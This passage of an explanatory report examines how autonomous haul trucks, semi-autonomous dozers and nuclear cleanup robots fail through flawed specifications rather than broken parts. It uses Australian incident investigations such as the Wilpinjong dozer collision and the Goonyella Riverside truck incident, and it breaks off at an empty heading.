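# Specification failures in autonomous machines at mines and nuclear cleanup sites

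## How these machines work and what a specification is

Driverless trucks and dozers move rock at open-pit mines, and remotely operated robots inspect, cut and carry away material inside damaged reactors and nuclear waste plants. Both industries use these machines to keep people away from danger, and both have had accidents and near misses with them. Sometimes a part broke, such as a brake, sensor or cable. At other times every part worked and the machine followed its instructions, but the instructions were wrong or assumed conditions that did not hold, such as a dry road, an empty work area or a working radio link. Fixing this second kind of failure requires changing the specification, not the parts. The specification states what the machine should do, under which rules and in what conditions.

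### How many there are

The first commercial driverless haul trucks started work in Chile and Australia in 2008, according to *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study for the US occupational safety institute NIOSH. By 2022 the world had 1,070 of them, 706 in Australia, and a forecast put the total above 1,800 by the end of 2025. The total grew much faster than that, and the trade publication Mining Technology reported 2,080 trucks in July 2024 and 3,832 a year later. It expected close to 5,000 by the end of 2030, but GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) already put the total at 5,684 in July 2026. This is the best world total available, though it includes trucks that are only ready for autonomy, so the number running without a driver is lower. China has 3,843 of the trucks, up from 562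 two years earlier.

Suppliers' own totals are not directly comparable with GlobalData's count. CiDi, a Chinese company, had more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines in July 2026, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do*. By August it had shipped more than 1,900 trucks, according to Gonzalez (2026) in *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*. EACON, another supplier, says it has delivered more than 3,000 worldwide, according to the trade magazine Skillings. The two companies' reported shipments add up to more than GlobalData's count for all of China. Some of those trucks went abroad and others may not be in use, but GlobalData may also have missed some.

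Elsewhere the fleets are older and the trucks are often enormous. In April 2026 the Japanese manufacturer Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th "ultra-class" autonomous truck, which can carry 290 tonnes. About 90% of the haul trucks at Rio Tinto's iron ore mines in Western Australia drive themselves. Roy Hill, another Australian iron ore mine, instead converted its trucks to run autonomously. Its 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

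Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched internationally for incident records and found detailed ones only in Australia, which had roughly a quarter of the world's driverless trucks in 2025. So most of what outsiders know about how these trucks go wrong comes from Australia, and almost none comes from the country with the largest fleet.

### From a line on a map to a moving truck

A haul truck carries rock from an excavator to a crusher, stockpile or waste dump, drives back empty and repeats the trip all shift. An autonomous haulage system does this without a driver. The term covers the trucks, the digital mine map, the radio network and the control room, because the trucks can't work without the other three.

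A mine builder working at a computer first draws a map of the roads, intersections, and loading and dumping areas that the trucks may use. Pascoe (2023) interviewed 25 workers at a Western Australian mine for *From truck driver to systems engineer* and found that their work had come to include building this virtual mine, clearing the objects that trucks detect, and calling trucks in to load. The map can differ from the actual mine. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes an intersection and a turning loop that existed in the control system, but nothing in the pit marked the intersection for people driving there.

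A central computer then chooses a shovel for the truck and the best route to it, as ASME's *Self-Driving Mining Trucks* explains. Komatsu divides the work between two programs, which Equipment World's *How Komatsu’s autonomous haul trucks work* (2018) describes. Dispatch tracks every vehicle and assigns loads and dumping points, while FrontRunner guides the trucks and manages traffic.

Before the truck moves, the system reserves a stretch of road ahead of it, which mine workers call the truck's permission line. Screens in nearby manned vehicles show this line as a bold coloured path running out from the truck. The driver of a water cart or a grader can use it to work out where the truck will go next, but only if they look at the screen and read it correctly.

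The truck follows its path using satellite positioning, aided by gyroscopes, and detects what is around it with radar and lasers. The system also checks that the truck is within its lane. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) quotes incident summaries in which the outline of a truck crossed the edge of its lane and the system commanded a stop in response.

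Several other things can halt a truck:

- An obstacle sensor at the front or back detects something in the way.
- A manned vehicle's virtual boundary, or "safety bubble", crosses the truck's lane. The bubble exists only in software, and the system draws it from the position that the vehicle reports.
- The truck loses its radio link.
- Somebody presses an emergency stop button. In Komatsu's system there is one in the control room and one in every vehicle, and any of them stops the whole driverless fleet.

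A bubble can stop a truck well before it meets another vehicle, but it protects only vehicles that are reporting their position. The truck has only its obstacle sensors to detect a boulder or a car without position-reporting equipment.

### Two ways of standing still

A stationary truck may be in one of two modes that look very similar from a distance. In exception mode, the truck has stopped because something is blocking it, and it may drive on by itself once the path is clear. In suspended mode, it cannot move until a person releases it. Lights on the truck show which mode it is in.

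The block that holds a truck in exception mode can be non-physical and invisible to a person standing nearby. Suppose a parked car near the truck loses its radio link. The system projects a safety bubble around the car, and the truck stops even though its own link is fine. If someone deactivates the car in the system, the bubble disappears, and the truck resumes its last command, sounds its horn twice and drives forward. Western Australia's Department of Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety (DMIRS) described this sequence after a near miss, and its *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) classes exception mode as unsafe for anyone approaching a truck.

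### The control room

People called controllers run the fleet from a room at the mine or in a distant city. Rio Tinto's controllers sit in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres from the pits. Chirgwin (2021) spent six years observing seven control rooms for *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms*, and worked shifts as a controller at one of them. Chirgwin describes how controllers carry out the mine's plan for the day by allocating trucks, watching several systems at once and talking constantly to people in the pit.

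Estimates of how many trucks one person can supervise range from about 25 to around 100. A controller quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues said about 25, with one builder drawing roads for them, and called the work "relentless". A manager at Komatsu's software subsidiary told Equipment World that a good operator could handle up to 30 once the loading and dumping points were set up. CiDi says around 100 for a system it sells, but no public source shows what that system's operators have to do when several trucks stop at the same time.

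Controllers also cannot tell directly what the road is like. A driver in the cab can notice a wet patch and ease off, but with driverless trucks, somebody in the pit has to report a slippery ramp by radio before the controller can slow them.

Some mines also use semi-autonomous dozers, which push loose rock along parallel strips called slots. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a system in New South Wales in which the operator assigns a dozer to a slot and makes the first push by remote control. The dozer then repeats the push by itself until it finishes the job or completes 12 passes, at which point the operator must reconnect. One operator can supervise up to four dozers.

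### Robots where nobody can follow

Unlike autonomous mining machines, nuclear robots usually have a person driving them throughout by teleoperation, which means control from a distance through cameras and a data link. Those that go into damaged reactors often trail a cable for power and video, or ride on the end of a long pole. Nuclear robots tend to come in ones and twos, for a particular job in a particular room.

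Luckcuck (2019), in *Workshop Report*, describes four British examples that nuclear operators brought to a meeting with the national regulator. The simplest was a robotic arm in a sealed box, whose every movement was controlled by an operator at a workstation elsewhere. MASCOT, a pair of arms for maintenance inside the JET fusion reactor, copied the movements of a matching pair in the operator's hands and gave the operator some sense of the force on the grippers. Returning to its home position was about all it could do by itself. The other two machines, both laser cutters, were more autonomous. With one of them, the operator could pick the start and end of a cut, let the software plan the path between, and check a virtual run before cutting any metal.

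These machines all have less freedom than a driverless truck, which itself has little. Luckcuck defines an autonomous system as one that uses artificial intelligence to decide what to do without human intervention, but only from the actions its designers gave it. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner can choose when to recharge but not whether to leave the house.

The two industries differ most in what happens after a machine stops. Stopping when in doubt is usually a good rule for a haul truck. A truck that halts on a level road with its brakes on costs the mine money but seldom threatens anyone, and a technician can drive out and recover it. The same rule may be wrong for a robot in a reactor, because a robot that halts beside melted fuel may stay there permanently. Radiation keeps degrading its electronics, nobody can walk in to repair it, and it may block the only route for the next robot.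 At the workshop in Luckcuck's report, participants worried that a failed robot would bring people back into the hazard it was meant to keep them out of, and that sites could accumulate radioactive "dead" robots. They wanted to be able to pull a robot out to a safe maintenance area whatever had gone wrong.

### What goes into a specification

A machine can carry out a bad instruction perfectly. In an invented example, a householder sets a sprinkler timer to water the lawn for twenty minutes at six every morning. One November morning, the temperature is below zero. The timer, valve and hose all work, and the sprinkler runs as set, but spray drifts onto the front path and freezes, and the postman slips on it.

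An *objective* is what someone sets a machine to achieve. The householder set the sprinkler to water for twenty minutes at six. A truck's objective might be to reach a coordinate at the waste dump, and a dozer's might be to complete a push. Objectives like these include no conditions about ice or people.

Its *operating envelope*, the conditions under which it should work, was any morning above freezing, but nobody wrote that down. Engineers also call the envelope the operational design domain. For a mine truck, it includes road grip, slope, radio coverage and who may be nearby. Komatsu's description of a suitable mine is largely an operating envelope: wide and well-maintained roads, simple fixed courses, barricades around the driverless area, and few manned vehicles inside it. For a cleanup robot, the envelope includes radiation dose and the shape of the space. Luckcuck notes that heat and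 force can warp the inside of a fusion reactor, so a movement planned on the old dimensions could drive an arm into the wall.

The *safe state* is the condition a machine should enter when something goes wrong. For the sprinkler, this is a closed valve, and for a truck it is usually standing still with the brakes on. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the Department of Mines and Petroleum, defines it more loosely as any condition in which a hazardous event is unlikely if autonomous activity continues, whether the equipment is running or shut down. That definition also suits nuclear work, where the safe state may be a position some metres back along the cable.

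A *safety function* is a part of the system whose only job is to prevent a named harm. A frost sensor that held the valve shut would be one. Sellafield, the British nuclear site, had one on its laser cutter, a "fuse curtain" that removes the power if the beam cuts outside the permitted area. The curtain works even if the cutting software is wrong. Most nuclear operators at the 2019 workshop preferred this kind of protection. By default, they assumed that software would fail and made no safety claims for it.

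A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. Nobody writes one for a sprinkler, but if the householder had, it would have had to claim that the sprinkler never runs in frost, so the path will not ice over. A reviewer could then have asked what prevents the sprinkler from running in frost.

If the valve had jammed open and flooded the garden, that would have been a *hardware fault*, in which a physical component stops working as designed. The ice on the path was a *specification failure*, in which the machine's parts work as built but harm or near-harm occurs because its objective, rules or assumed conditions are wrong or incomplete. Real incidents are often harder to classify, because a broken part may start a chain of events that a bad rule then makes dangerous.

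The Western Australian code covers both faults and errors in the specification. Under its design rule for faults, the system should shut down to a safe condition if elements of it fail. Errors in the specification appear mostly in an appendix of risks for mines to consider, including trucks that slide, outdated survey plans, and a remote restart by someone who cannot see what is around the vehicle. A shutdown rule can act on a jammed valve because there is a failure to detect. Nothing had failed on the frosty morning, so the water would have stayed off only if someone had included the temperature in the specification.

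## How to tell a specification failure from a hardware fault

An investigator who finds a driverless truck resting against a bank of earth cannot see which kind of failure put it there. A seized brake and a bad rule can leave the same tyre marks. The sprinkler was easy to classify because the example included its own causes, but at a mine somebody has to work them out from logs, parts and people's memories. An investigator can do it in this order:

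1. Reconstruct the machine's commands and modes, second by second if the logs allow.
2. Find out whether any physical part departed from its design.
3. Ask whether a flawless copy of the machine, given the same instructions in the same conditions, would have done the same thing.
4. If it would have, locate the error. It may lie in the objective, the operating envelope, the stop and restart rules, the map or other input data, or what people could see.

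### Running the procedure

A part's behaviour only makes sense alongside the command it was carrying out, so the timeline should include the last command, every change of mode and who or what caused it, the positions and map the system was using, and what the people nearby could see on their screens and through their windows.

The investigator then compares how each part behaved with how it was designed to behave, which may not be what people would have wanted that day. If the design allows a truck 40 metres to stop and it stops in 40, the brakes worked, even if there was a car 30 metres ahead. Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote a regulator's summary of a 2017 incident in which a truck slid, which concluded that the truck "operated as designed". That finding makes a hardware fault unlikely, but it doesn't establish whether the design was right.

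One test is to imagine a copy of the machine with no physical faults but the same software, map and commands, working in the same weather and around the same people. The incident is a hardware fault if the copy would have avoided it, and a specification failure if the copy would have done the same thing. The copy must have the exact software version that the machine had that day, which can be hard to determine. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that manufacturers give mines limited information about what an update changes.

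A programming mistake counts as a specification failure even if the written rule was correct, because every copy of the program has the mistake and replacing parts won't fix it. The record should still note that the written rule was correct, so that the manufacturer changes the code rather than the rule.

A mine can run this test in practice by putting another truck of the same model through the same sequence on a closed road, or by searching its records for other trucks that did the same thing in the same conditions.

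The table below gives an example for each place where the error may lie. Some come from Pascoe, McGough and Jansz's analysis of truck incidents at a Western Australian mine (World Safety Journal, 2022). A windrow is a bank of loose rock along the edge of a road or dump.

| Where the error lies | What to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Would reaching the goal cause harm? | The dumping point is behind a windrow, so the truck tries to reverse over it |
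| Operating envelope | Did anyone decide whether the machine should work in these conditions? | Trucks keep running through a thunderstorm |
| Stop and restart rules | Did stopping or starting again create the danger? | A truck brakes hard when it loses its network, and slides out of its lane |
| Map or other input data | Did the data match the ground? | Somebody enters the wrong boundary for a driverless drill, and it crosses a line of cones into an area with a manned drill |
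| What people could see | Could a person nearby tell what the machine would do next? | A driver has no sign that other trucks cannot yet detect the truck he has just started |

### When a part breaks and a rule makes it dangerous

Some incidents need two entries. The near miss in exception mode described earlier, in which trucks drove forward as workers tried to board them, began with a hardware fault. A trailer providing wireless coverage failed, according to WorkSafe WA's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* (2021). Two trucks then stopped, as their rules required, and the mine sent two operators to recover them.

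To classify a case like this, the investigator can ask what would have happened without each cause. If the trailer had kept working, the trucks would not have stopped and nobody would have gone out to board them. If the trailer had failed but the trucks could not move until a person released them, the operators would have climbed onto trucks that stayed still. Removing either cause prevents the near miss, so the investigator should record both a hardware fault in the communications trailer and a specification failure in the restart rule, each with its own repair. If a better rule would have made no difference, the investigator should record only the hardware fault.

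Without the second entry, investigators tend to treat the broken part as the whole explanation. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz attributed 38 driverless truck incidents at the mine they studied to communication loss, and found that losing the network stopped trucks immediately and often sent them out of their lanes. Managers who read only "communication loss" will buy a better network, which should reduce the number of sudden stops. They may never ask whether a truck needs to brake that hard when it loses its connection.

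### Three incidents from Western Australia

In October 2018 a driverless truck stopped on a ramp in an open pit, and the mine set up a single lane for other trucks to get past. A worker who came to recover the stopped truck manually started it and drove up the ramp into the path of a passing truck, and the two collided.

According to the regulator's summary, the recovered truck's site awareness system, which broadcasts the truck's position to other vehicles, "was not fully operational". This could mean that a unit was broken. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues instead describe a delay between the truck's restart and the start of the broadcast, and conclude that every component "functioned as intended". Their account is more specific, and a mine could check it by restarting several other trucks and timing the delay.

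If the delay is normal, a truck of the same design with no faults would also have had it, and the collision would still have happened. In that case, the incident is a specification failure with two errors. The restart rule let a person drive the truck before other vehicles could detect it, and the driver had no indication that it was still undetectable and could not see the other truck coming up behind. The first error could be corrected by an interlock that held the brakes on until the broadcast began, or by keeping the passing lane closed during a recovery. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite this collision as a reason to supplement failure-based methods with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which also covers unsafe commands and missing feedback.

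In June 2014 an autonomous truck mounted a windrow while a "check driver" was in the cab to calibrate it. The driver had apparently switched the truck to manual mode accidentally 15 seconds earlier. Nobody was hurt, and the mine suspended its autonomous fleet.

This was probably a specification failure, either in the rule for changing modes or in what the driver could see. The public summary mentions no broken part, and a truck with no faults would have responded to the switch in the same way. But the evidence is thin, because the summary doesn't describe the switch. It also doesn't mention whether a light or sound signaled the change, or whether the change required confirmation. If there was a warning lamp and it had burnt out, the incident involved both a hardware fault and a specification failure.

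Haight and Burgess-Limerick examined 76 incidents in US mining records, on equipment such as conveyors and automatic doors. Most involved an accidental change of mode or a person who didn't know which mode was on. Such incidents are easy to record as operator error, but when different people make the same mistake on different machines, better training is unlikely to be enough. For drill controls with several modes, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suggest a sound that identifies the current mode, so that the operator doesn't have to look.

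In January 2018 lightning struck an empty driverless truck as it climbed a ramp. The front right tyre exploded and badly damaged the deck, engine, cab and autonomy cabinet. *Autonomous truck significantly damaged by lightning strike* (Department of Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety, 2018) reports a tyre specialist's preliminary finding of pyrolysis, in which heat breaks the tyre down chemically. No earlier damage to the tyre had contributed.

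The procedure is hard to apply to this case. A part broke, which suggests a hardware fault, but lightning would have wrecked even a flawless copy, which suggests a specification failure. The same problem comes up whenever a component is too weak for its surroundings, because a critic can blame either the component or the decision to use it there.

A part's rating, the conditions its maker designed it to withstand, can distinguish the two. A failure within the rating is a hardware fault, while a failure outside it, in conditions that the operating envelope allowed or never mentioned, is a specification failure. Nothing in the public record suggests that the tyre's maker designed it to survive lightning. DMIRS listed as a contributory cause that the hazards of lightning, including those of working when lightning was likely, "were not identified". The tyre's failure was therefore a specification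 failure, and the error was in the operating envelope.

The event had nothing to do with the truck's autonomous functions, and the record should include that too. A manned truck on the same ramp would have done no better, and its driver might have died. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues would rather call the event a serious incident that automation avoided.

Later advice from the regulator supports the view that the error was in the envelope. WorkSafe WA's *Hazard of lightning strikes on vehicles* says lightning "cannot be prevented", and changing the component hasn't solved the problem either. Some operators filled tyres with nitrogen to prevent pyrolysis, but WorkSafe WA's *Hazard of lightning strikes on haul trucks* (2026) cites reports of nitrogen-filled tyres exploding. The 2026 document also lists five strikes on haul trucks between 2017 and 2025, two of which caused tyre explosions.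 It mostly recommends limits on work, including lightning monitoring, distance thresholds, and plans that set out who does what as a storm approaches. The limits have to cover parked trucks as well, because a tyre can explode up to 24 hours after a strike and throw debris 300 metres.

### How ICAM can hide a design error

Many Australian mines investigate incidents with the Incident Cause Analysis Method, or ICAM. The mining company BHP developed it with the psychologist James Reason, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) and others, and launched it in April 2000. Reason is known for the "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when the holes in several layers of defence line up.

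ICAM investigators sort the facts that contributed to an incident under four headings. The definitions below are based on OHSA's *ICAM Student Guide* (2017), a manual from an Australian training company. Each is followed by an entry that an investigator might make for the passing-lane collision.

- *Absent or failed defences* are last-minute safeguards, such as warning and detection systems, that were missing or did not work. (The truck was not broadcasting its position.)
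- *Individual or team actions* are errors or violations that led directly to the incident, typically by people in direct contact with the equipment. (The driver pulled into a lane that was in use.)
- *Task and environmental conditions* are the circumstances just before or during the incident. (There was a single lane on a ramp, and the driver couldn't see behind.)
- *Organisational factors* are the underlying weaknesses that produced the rest. (The recovery procedure did not cover passing lanes.)

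All four entries would be accurate, but none records that the truck could move before other vehicles could detect it. A mine that acted on them might rewrite the procedure and retrain the driver, but the next person to recover a truck would face the same delay and still get no warning of it.

The design error is easy to miss because it doesn't fit neatly under any of the headings. An engineer at the manufacturer probably wrote the restart rule, and that engineer never touched this truck, so would not appear under individual actions. The rule worked, so it doesn't look like a failed defence. OHSA describes organisational factors as things the organisation controls, but a mine does not control the manufacturer's software. The guide also teaches the "5 Whys", in which investigators keep asking why until they reach an organisational factor, need more data, or arrive at a point "beyond organizational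 control". An investigator could reasonably decide that the manufacturer's code is beyond the mine's control and stop there.

ICAM's designers did not intend this. OHSA tells investigators to look beyond human error and suggests asking whether design was a factor. An investigator who pursues that question will find the restart rule. But design is only one of 16 types of organisational factor, and the reporting form may leave little room for it. A 2015 manual for Queensland mines, which the guide quotes, used the same four headings and allowed no more than three causes under each. There is also no standard set of codes, so two mines can code the same event differently.

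Reports in other formats can have a similar slant. WorkSafe WA's account of the exception-mode near miss lists two things the operators did or failed to do as the first direct causes, followed by the trucks' return to autonomous mode. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz found the "root cause" types in the database at the mine they studied so uninformative that they reviewed and coded 1,223 incidents themselves. They also found that the mine had filed many driverless truck incidents under "financial" impacts instead of "safety", so anyone looking for earlier cases there would have to search both categories.

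A mine can keep ICAM and still catch these errors by adding a question at the top of the chart: did the machine do what its instructions required? If it did, the investigator lists the faulty instruction under organisational factors, along with whoever can change it, even if that is another company.

### Hindsight and operator error

After any accident, someone can write a rule that would have prevented it, such as requiring a second brake hose after one bursts, or a third after both burst. If the lack of such a rule counted as a specification failure, every hardware fault would be a specification failure.

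When a part breaks within its rating, a missing backup counts as a specification failure only if a standard, manual or safety case dated before the incident required the machine to survive that fault. Otherwise, a burst hose is a hardware fault. The mine may still decide to fit a second hose, but that improvement doesn't change the classification.

An incident is a specification failure if every part worked and a flawless copy of the machine would have done the same thing. This holds even if nobody could have foreseen the conditions, because the remedy is still a new rule. The record should mark such an incident as unforeseen, so that nobody later reads it as proof of carelessness. The lightning strike does not qualify as unforeseen, because DMIRS referred readers to a separate bulletin on lightning hazards. New South Wales had also issued an alert about lightning striking a stationary truck,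 apparently in 2008, judging by its number, SA08-03.

A harder objection is that one event can involve both operator error and a bad specification. In 2014 a driverless truck and a water cart collided at the unmarked intersection mentioned earlier. The missing markings were a specification failure. But someone could also call the collision operator error, because the water cart had a screen that displayed the truck's path and, according to WorkSafe WA's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*, its driver was not aware of that path.

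The investigator can apply the copy test to a driver by imagining another trained and alert driver in the same seat with the same information. If that driver would probably have done the same, the specification is the cause and the original driver's action is a step in the sequence. The water cart driver was working a night shift, and nobody had told staff what the new turning loop was for. Many competent drivers would have done the same, so the collision was a specification failure, and the error was the mismatch between the map and the ground.

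The test can also show that the driver was at fault. In January 2018 a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than 10 metres from a turning driverless truck, which had detected it and braked to a stop. The site's rules required the driver to give way, but the driver didn't, and then carried on without reporting it. Most trained drivers would have waited, so this was operator error.

Even then, the investigator should find out why the driver did it. Cikara, Dell and Raineri argue in a later issue of the World Safety Journal (2022) that a finding of human error should begin an investigation instead of ending it. They reviewed 17 ATSB reports on crashes between heavy vehicles and trains at level crossings, and 16 attributed the crash to driver error. Those crashes happened on public roads, so they are only indirect evidence about mines. But Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect the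 driver of the light vehicle had come to rely on driverless trucks always stopping. If other drivers at the mine have the same habit, the specification is wrong as well, because it assumes people will give way.

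## Mining machines that carried on or restarted when they should have stayed still

In four Australian incidents between February 2019 and August 2023, a driverless machine kept driving, or set off again, with a person or another machine in its path. No one was injured. One incident has a full public investigation, and another has a two-page report from a regulator. The other two have only a few lines from regulators and some press coverage, so any conclusions about them are less certain.

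### Wilpinjong, May 2019

On 27 May 2019, a semi-autonomous Caterpillar dozer at Wilpinjong, a Peabody Energy coal mine near Mudgee in New South Wales, reversed into a manned excavator and kept driving at it for about 14 seconds. The fullest account is the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019). Representatives of the mine, its workers and the regulator investigated the collision to find its causes, not to gather evidence for a prosecution.

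The dozers' slots began at the foot of a highwall, the steep face at the edge of the dig. After each push, a dozer reversed to the back of its slot, close to the wall. An excavator had to clear the material behind the slots. It usually worked in one half of the area while the dozers worked in the other, and then they swapped. The excavator piled what it dug into a windrow across the back of the slots, and this ridge separated it from the dozers. A site rule also barred manned machines from any slot in use.

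The mine had drawn two virtual boundaries around the area, which was about 300 metres long and 135 metres wide and held 30 slots. The outer boundary, part of a Leica dispatch system, was meant to keep vehicles out. It set off an alarm when a vehicle with Leica equipment crossed it, but could not stop the vehicle. The inner boundary, part of Caterpillar's control system, kept the dozers in by stopping any that tried to leave. Both boundaries acted only at their edges, so neither could prevent a collision between the excavator and the dozers, which were inside both.

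The dozers also had no way to detect the excavator. It had no Caterpillar positioning equipment, and a damaged boom sensor had disabled its Leica unit. Its operator relied on the radio and on what he could see.

- *Start of the shift.* The excavator operator sees a windrow behind slot 16 and begins work at the northern end.
- *About 10:30 am.* Two officials inspect the area. One of them sends the excavator to the top of the highwall to build a protective bank along the edge.
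- *About 12:30 pm.* The operator stops for a meal. Afterwards he discusses the rest of the shift with the trainee who is running the dozers and the trainee's instructor. Nobody goes through where each dozer is working, and he believes all three have moved south.
- *1:30 pm.* He starts scraping loose rock off the highwall, moving from north to south with the windrow between him and the slots.
- *About 1:40 pm.* The windrow ends beside slot 16. The excavator moves past the end of it and into the slot as a dozer reverses towards the wall. The trainee is trying to find out why a different dozer, about 50 metres away, has stopped pushing.
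- *The next 14 seconds.* The dozer shoves the excavator about 1.5 metres sideways into the base of the highwall. It then hits the excavator several more times while driving towards its programmed GPS coordinates. Its tracks lose grip, and five seconds later the control system registers a fault and stops it.

The excavator operator tried to call for help, but the radio channel was busy. By the time he got through on another channel, the dozer had stopped. The collision had damaged the excavator's ladder, so he had to wait in the cab until somebody drove the dozer away and a rescue team helped him down.

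The dozer stopped because its tracks slipped, and nothing in the regulator's account suggests that the collision alone would have stopped it. The excavator it hit weighed 120 tonnes and was up against a rock wall, but a pickup truck might not have resisted enough to make the tracks slip.

This was a specification failure. The NSW Resources Regulator found that the dozer stopped "as programmed" and reported no fault in it, so a dozer with no faults would have done the same. The operating envelope was based on the slot being empty, and the dozer's objective was to reach a set of coordinates, with no condition about what might be in its path. The damaged boom sensor was a hardware fault, but repairing it would probably not have prevented the collision. The Leica system raised an alarm only at the outer boundary, which the excavator did not cross, and it did not control the dozers. At best, a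 working unit might have shown the excavator on a screen, but the trainee was not watching it.

The investigators used ICAM and listed 19 contributing factors. Seven were things that individuals or teams did or failed to do, such as the excavator operator's choice to work towards the dozers. Two others were the excavator's lack of position awareness and its lack of collision avoidance. The list did not include the dozer driving on after it hit something, a kind of design error that can be missed when causes are sorted under ICAM's headings.

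### A barrier that suited one dozer

The mine had one semi-autonomous dozer when it began using the system in 2015, three in 2017 and four in 2018, although one of the four was in maintenance on the day of the collision. More dozers meant more moves between slots, and the investigators called the windrow an unreliable barrier because the dozers moved so often. They counted at least five remote-control movements before 1:30 pm that day, which they considered unusually many. The mine had assessed the risks of running several dozers, but had not considered whether the extra movement required more protection.

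The trainee also had more to watch. The main screen showed four camera views from the dozer the trainee had selected, and a side panel showed two small views from each of the others. Haight and Burgess-Limerick thought it understandable that someone busy with one dozer did not foresee a collision involving another. Other cameras overlooked the whole area, but nobody had reset them that day, and their picture shared a screen with the dispatch system.

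The mine had also replaced the larger excavators it used in the area, which it considered less efficient. After the collision, investigators noticed that the smaller excavator's cab was at about the same height as the ripper box, a heavy steel assembly on the back of the dozer. At a different angle, the dozer might have hit the cab.

The mine's risk assessment had identified collision avoidance as a possible addition to the windrow, but the mine decided that it was not "reasonably practicable". Under this legal test, an operator must reduce a risk unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The regulator did not rule on whether the mine had applied the test correctly, and its preliminary assessment found no material breaches of safety law. But the equipment was available. The dozers already had it, and the mine had fitted it to the excavator by the time the report came out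 in October, about four months after the collision. The mine may have had a cost estimate that justified its earlier decision, but the report does not include one.

The excavator and the dozers now track each other's positions by satellite. A dozer sets off an alert when it comes within 25 metres of the excavator's pivot point, and stops automatically at 20 metres. It also stops if the excavator enters an active slot. Everyone who enters the area must carry a portable device that can stop all semi-autonomous dozers within 400 metres. Manned machines must stay at least two slots away from a working dozer.

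The regulator says that with these controls in place, the mine no longer needs windrows inside the area. This removes a barrier that people often failed to maintain, but the mine now relies more on the electronics. The excavator's Leica unit was broken on the day of the collision, and the new equipment could also break. A checklist now requires the control room to confirm that the equipment is working before operations begin. The published description does not cover what the dozers do if the excavator's signal disappears halfway through a shift, and anyone specifying a similar system should decide this too.

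### Western Australia, December 2019

Significant Incident Report 286 covers the near miss in exception mode, in which two driverless trucks set off as workers were about to board them. Staff had misunderstood why the trucks had stopped. Haight and Burgess-Limerick match the report to an entry in the regulator's database dated 29 December 2019. The events ran as follows:

1. A communications trailer fails. Manned vehicles nearby lose their connection, and their safety bubbles stop two trucks.
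2. Staff believe that the trucks have lost their own connection and cannot restart by themselves. The mine sends two operators to recover them.
3. Because of the same belief, somebody gives instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area.
4. As the operators reach the trucks, somebody deactivates the last of those vehicles and its bubble disappears. The trucks sound their horns and resume their last command.
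5. One operator gets into a cab and takes control. The other moves out of the way as the second truck drives past.

The trucks were still connected, and only the bubble was keeping them still, so deactivating the last vehicle had the same effect as a start command. Deactivating the other vehicles would have been harmless if the trucks had lost communication, as the staff believed. The database entry repeats the staff's mistake, which WorkSafe WA corrected in the later report.

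According to WorkSafe WA, contributory causes included staff being able to override critical safety functions and the trucks not detecting a person about to board. Earlier communication problems may also have made the operators less alert to the danger. The horn helped, because both operators reacted when they heard it.

The regulator told mines to review their boarding procedures, assess the risk of any manual override, and make sure people in the field can recognise when a truck is safe to approach. It also suggested that they consider moving stopped trucks by remote control or having them follow another vehicle, but it did not tell anyone to change the restart rule.

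The restart rule was therefore very likely a specification failure, although this is an inference. It fits the account of Haight and Burgess-Limerick, who attribute the event to poor feedback or understanding rather than a breakdown. They write that it happened "despite all systems functioning as designed", which is true of the trucks but not of the trailer.

### Goonyella Riverside, August 2023

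The third incident happened at Goonyella Riverside, a coal mine in Queensland run by BHP Mitsubishi Alliance. Communications failed on a circuit used by driverless trucks while one was in position at an excavator. The excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. As the operator was returning, communications came back and the truck began reversing towards the excavator. The operator could not move the boom out of the way in time, and the truck damaged a hydraulic cylinder on the excavator's arm.

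The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Recent High Potential Incidents* (2023) gives this account in a single paragraph without naming the mine. Australia's Mining Monthly identified the mine in *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* and asked Jacques le Roux, the state's chief inspector of coal mines, about the cause. He said the equipment involved had no defects.

If so, the truck did what another truck of the same design would have done, and the incident was a specification failure. Trucks normally reverse up to an excavator to be loaded, so the excavator's presence alone would not have made the movement abnormal. This time, nobody was at the excavator's controls, and the specification was apparently written on the assumption that an operator would be there whenever a truck backed in.

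It is not clear from the public account who or what restarted the truck. The order of events suggests that it continued by itself when communications returned. But Jason Hill of the Mining and Energy Union referred to a "system reset" and said that people operating machines remotely need clear guidelines on starting them safely. That could mean somebody in a control room restarted the truck. The specification would still be at fault if it let that person do so without checking with the excavator operator. Neither source explains the outage, so there may also have been a hardware fault in the network.

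The inspectorate did not state a cause. Among other things, it asked mines whether an alarm sounds before trucks start up after an outage, whether someone must first contact every operator on the circuit, and whether they had considered fitting excavators with a function that recognises when the operator is not seated. A seat-detection function would directly address what went wrong at Goonyella Riverside. Contacting every operator by radio would help only if an operator who had left the cab could still hear the call, or if the trucks stayed stopped until every operator answered.

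Le Roux said the mine operator is responsible for working with manufacturers on controls such as proximity detection. Hill wanted a stricter rule that no vehicle operate while a worker is on the ground nearby. His rule would have prevented this collision, but a mine can follow it only if it can reliably detect when somebody has stepped down from a machine.

### Christmas Creek, February 2019

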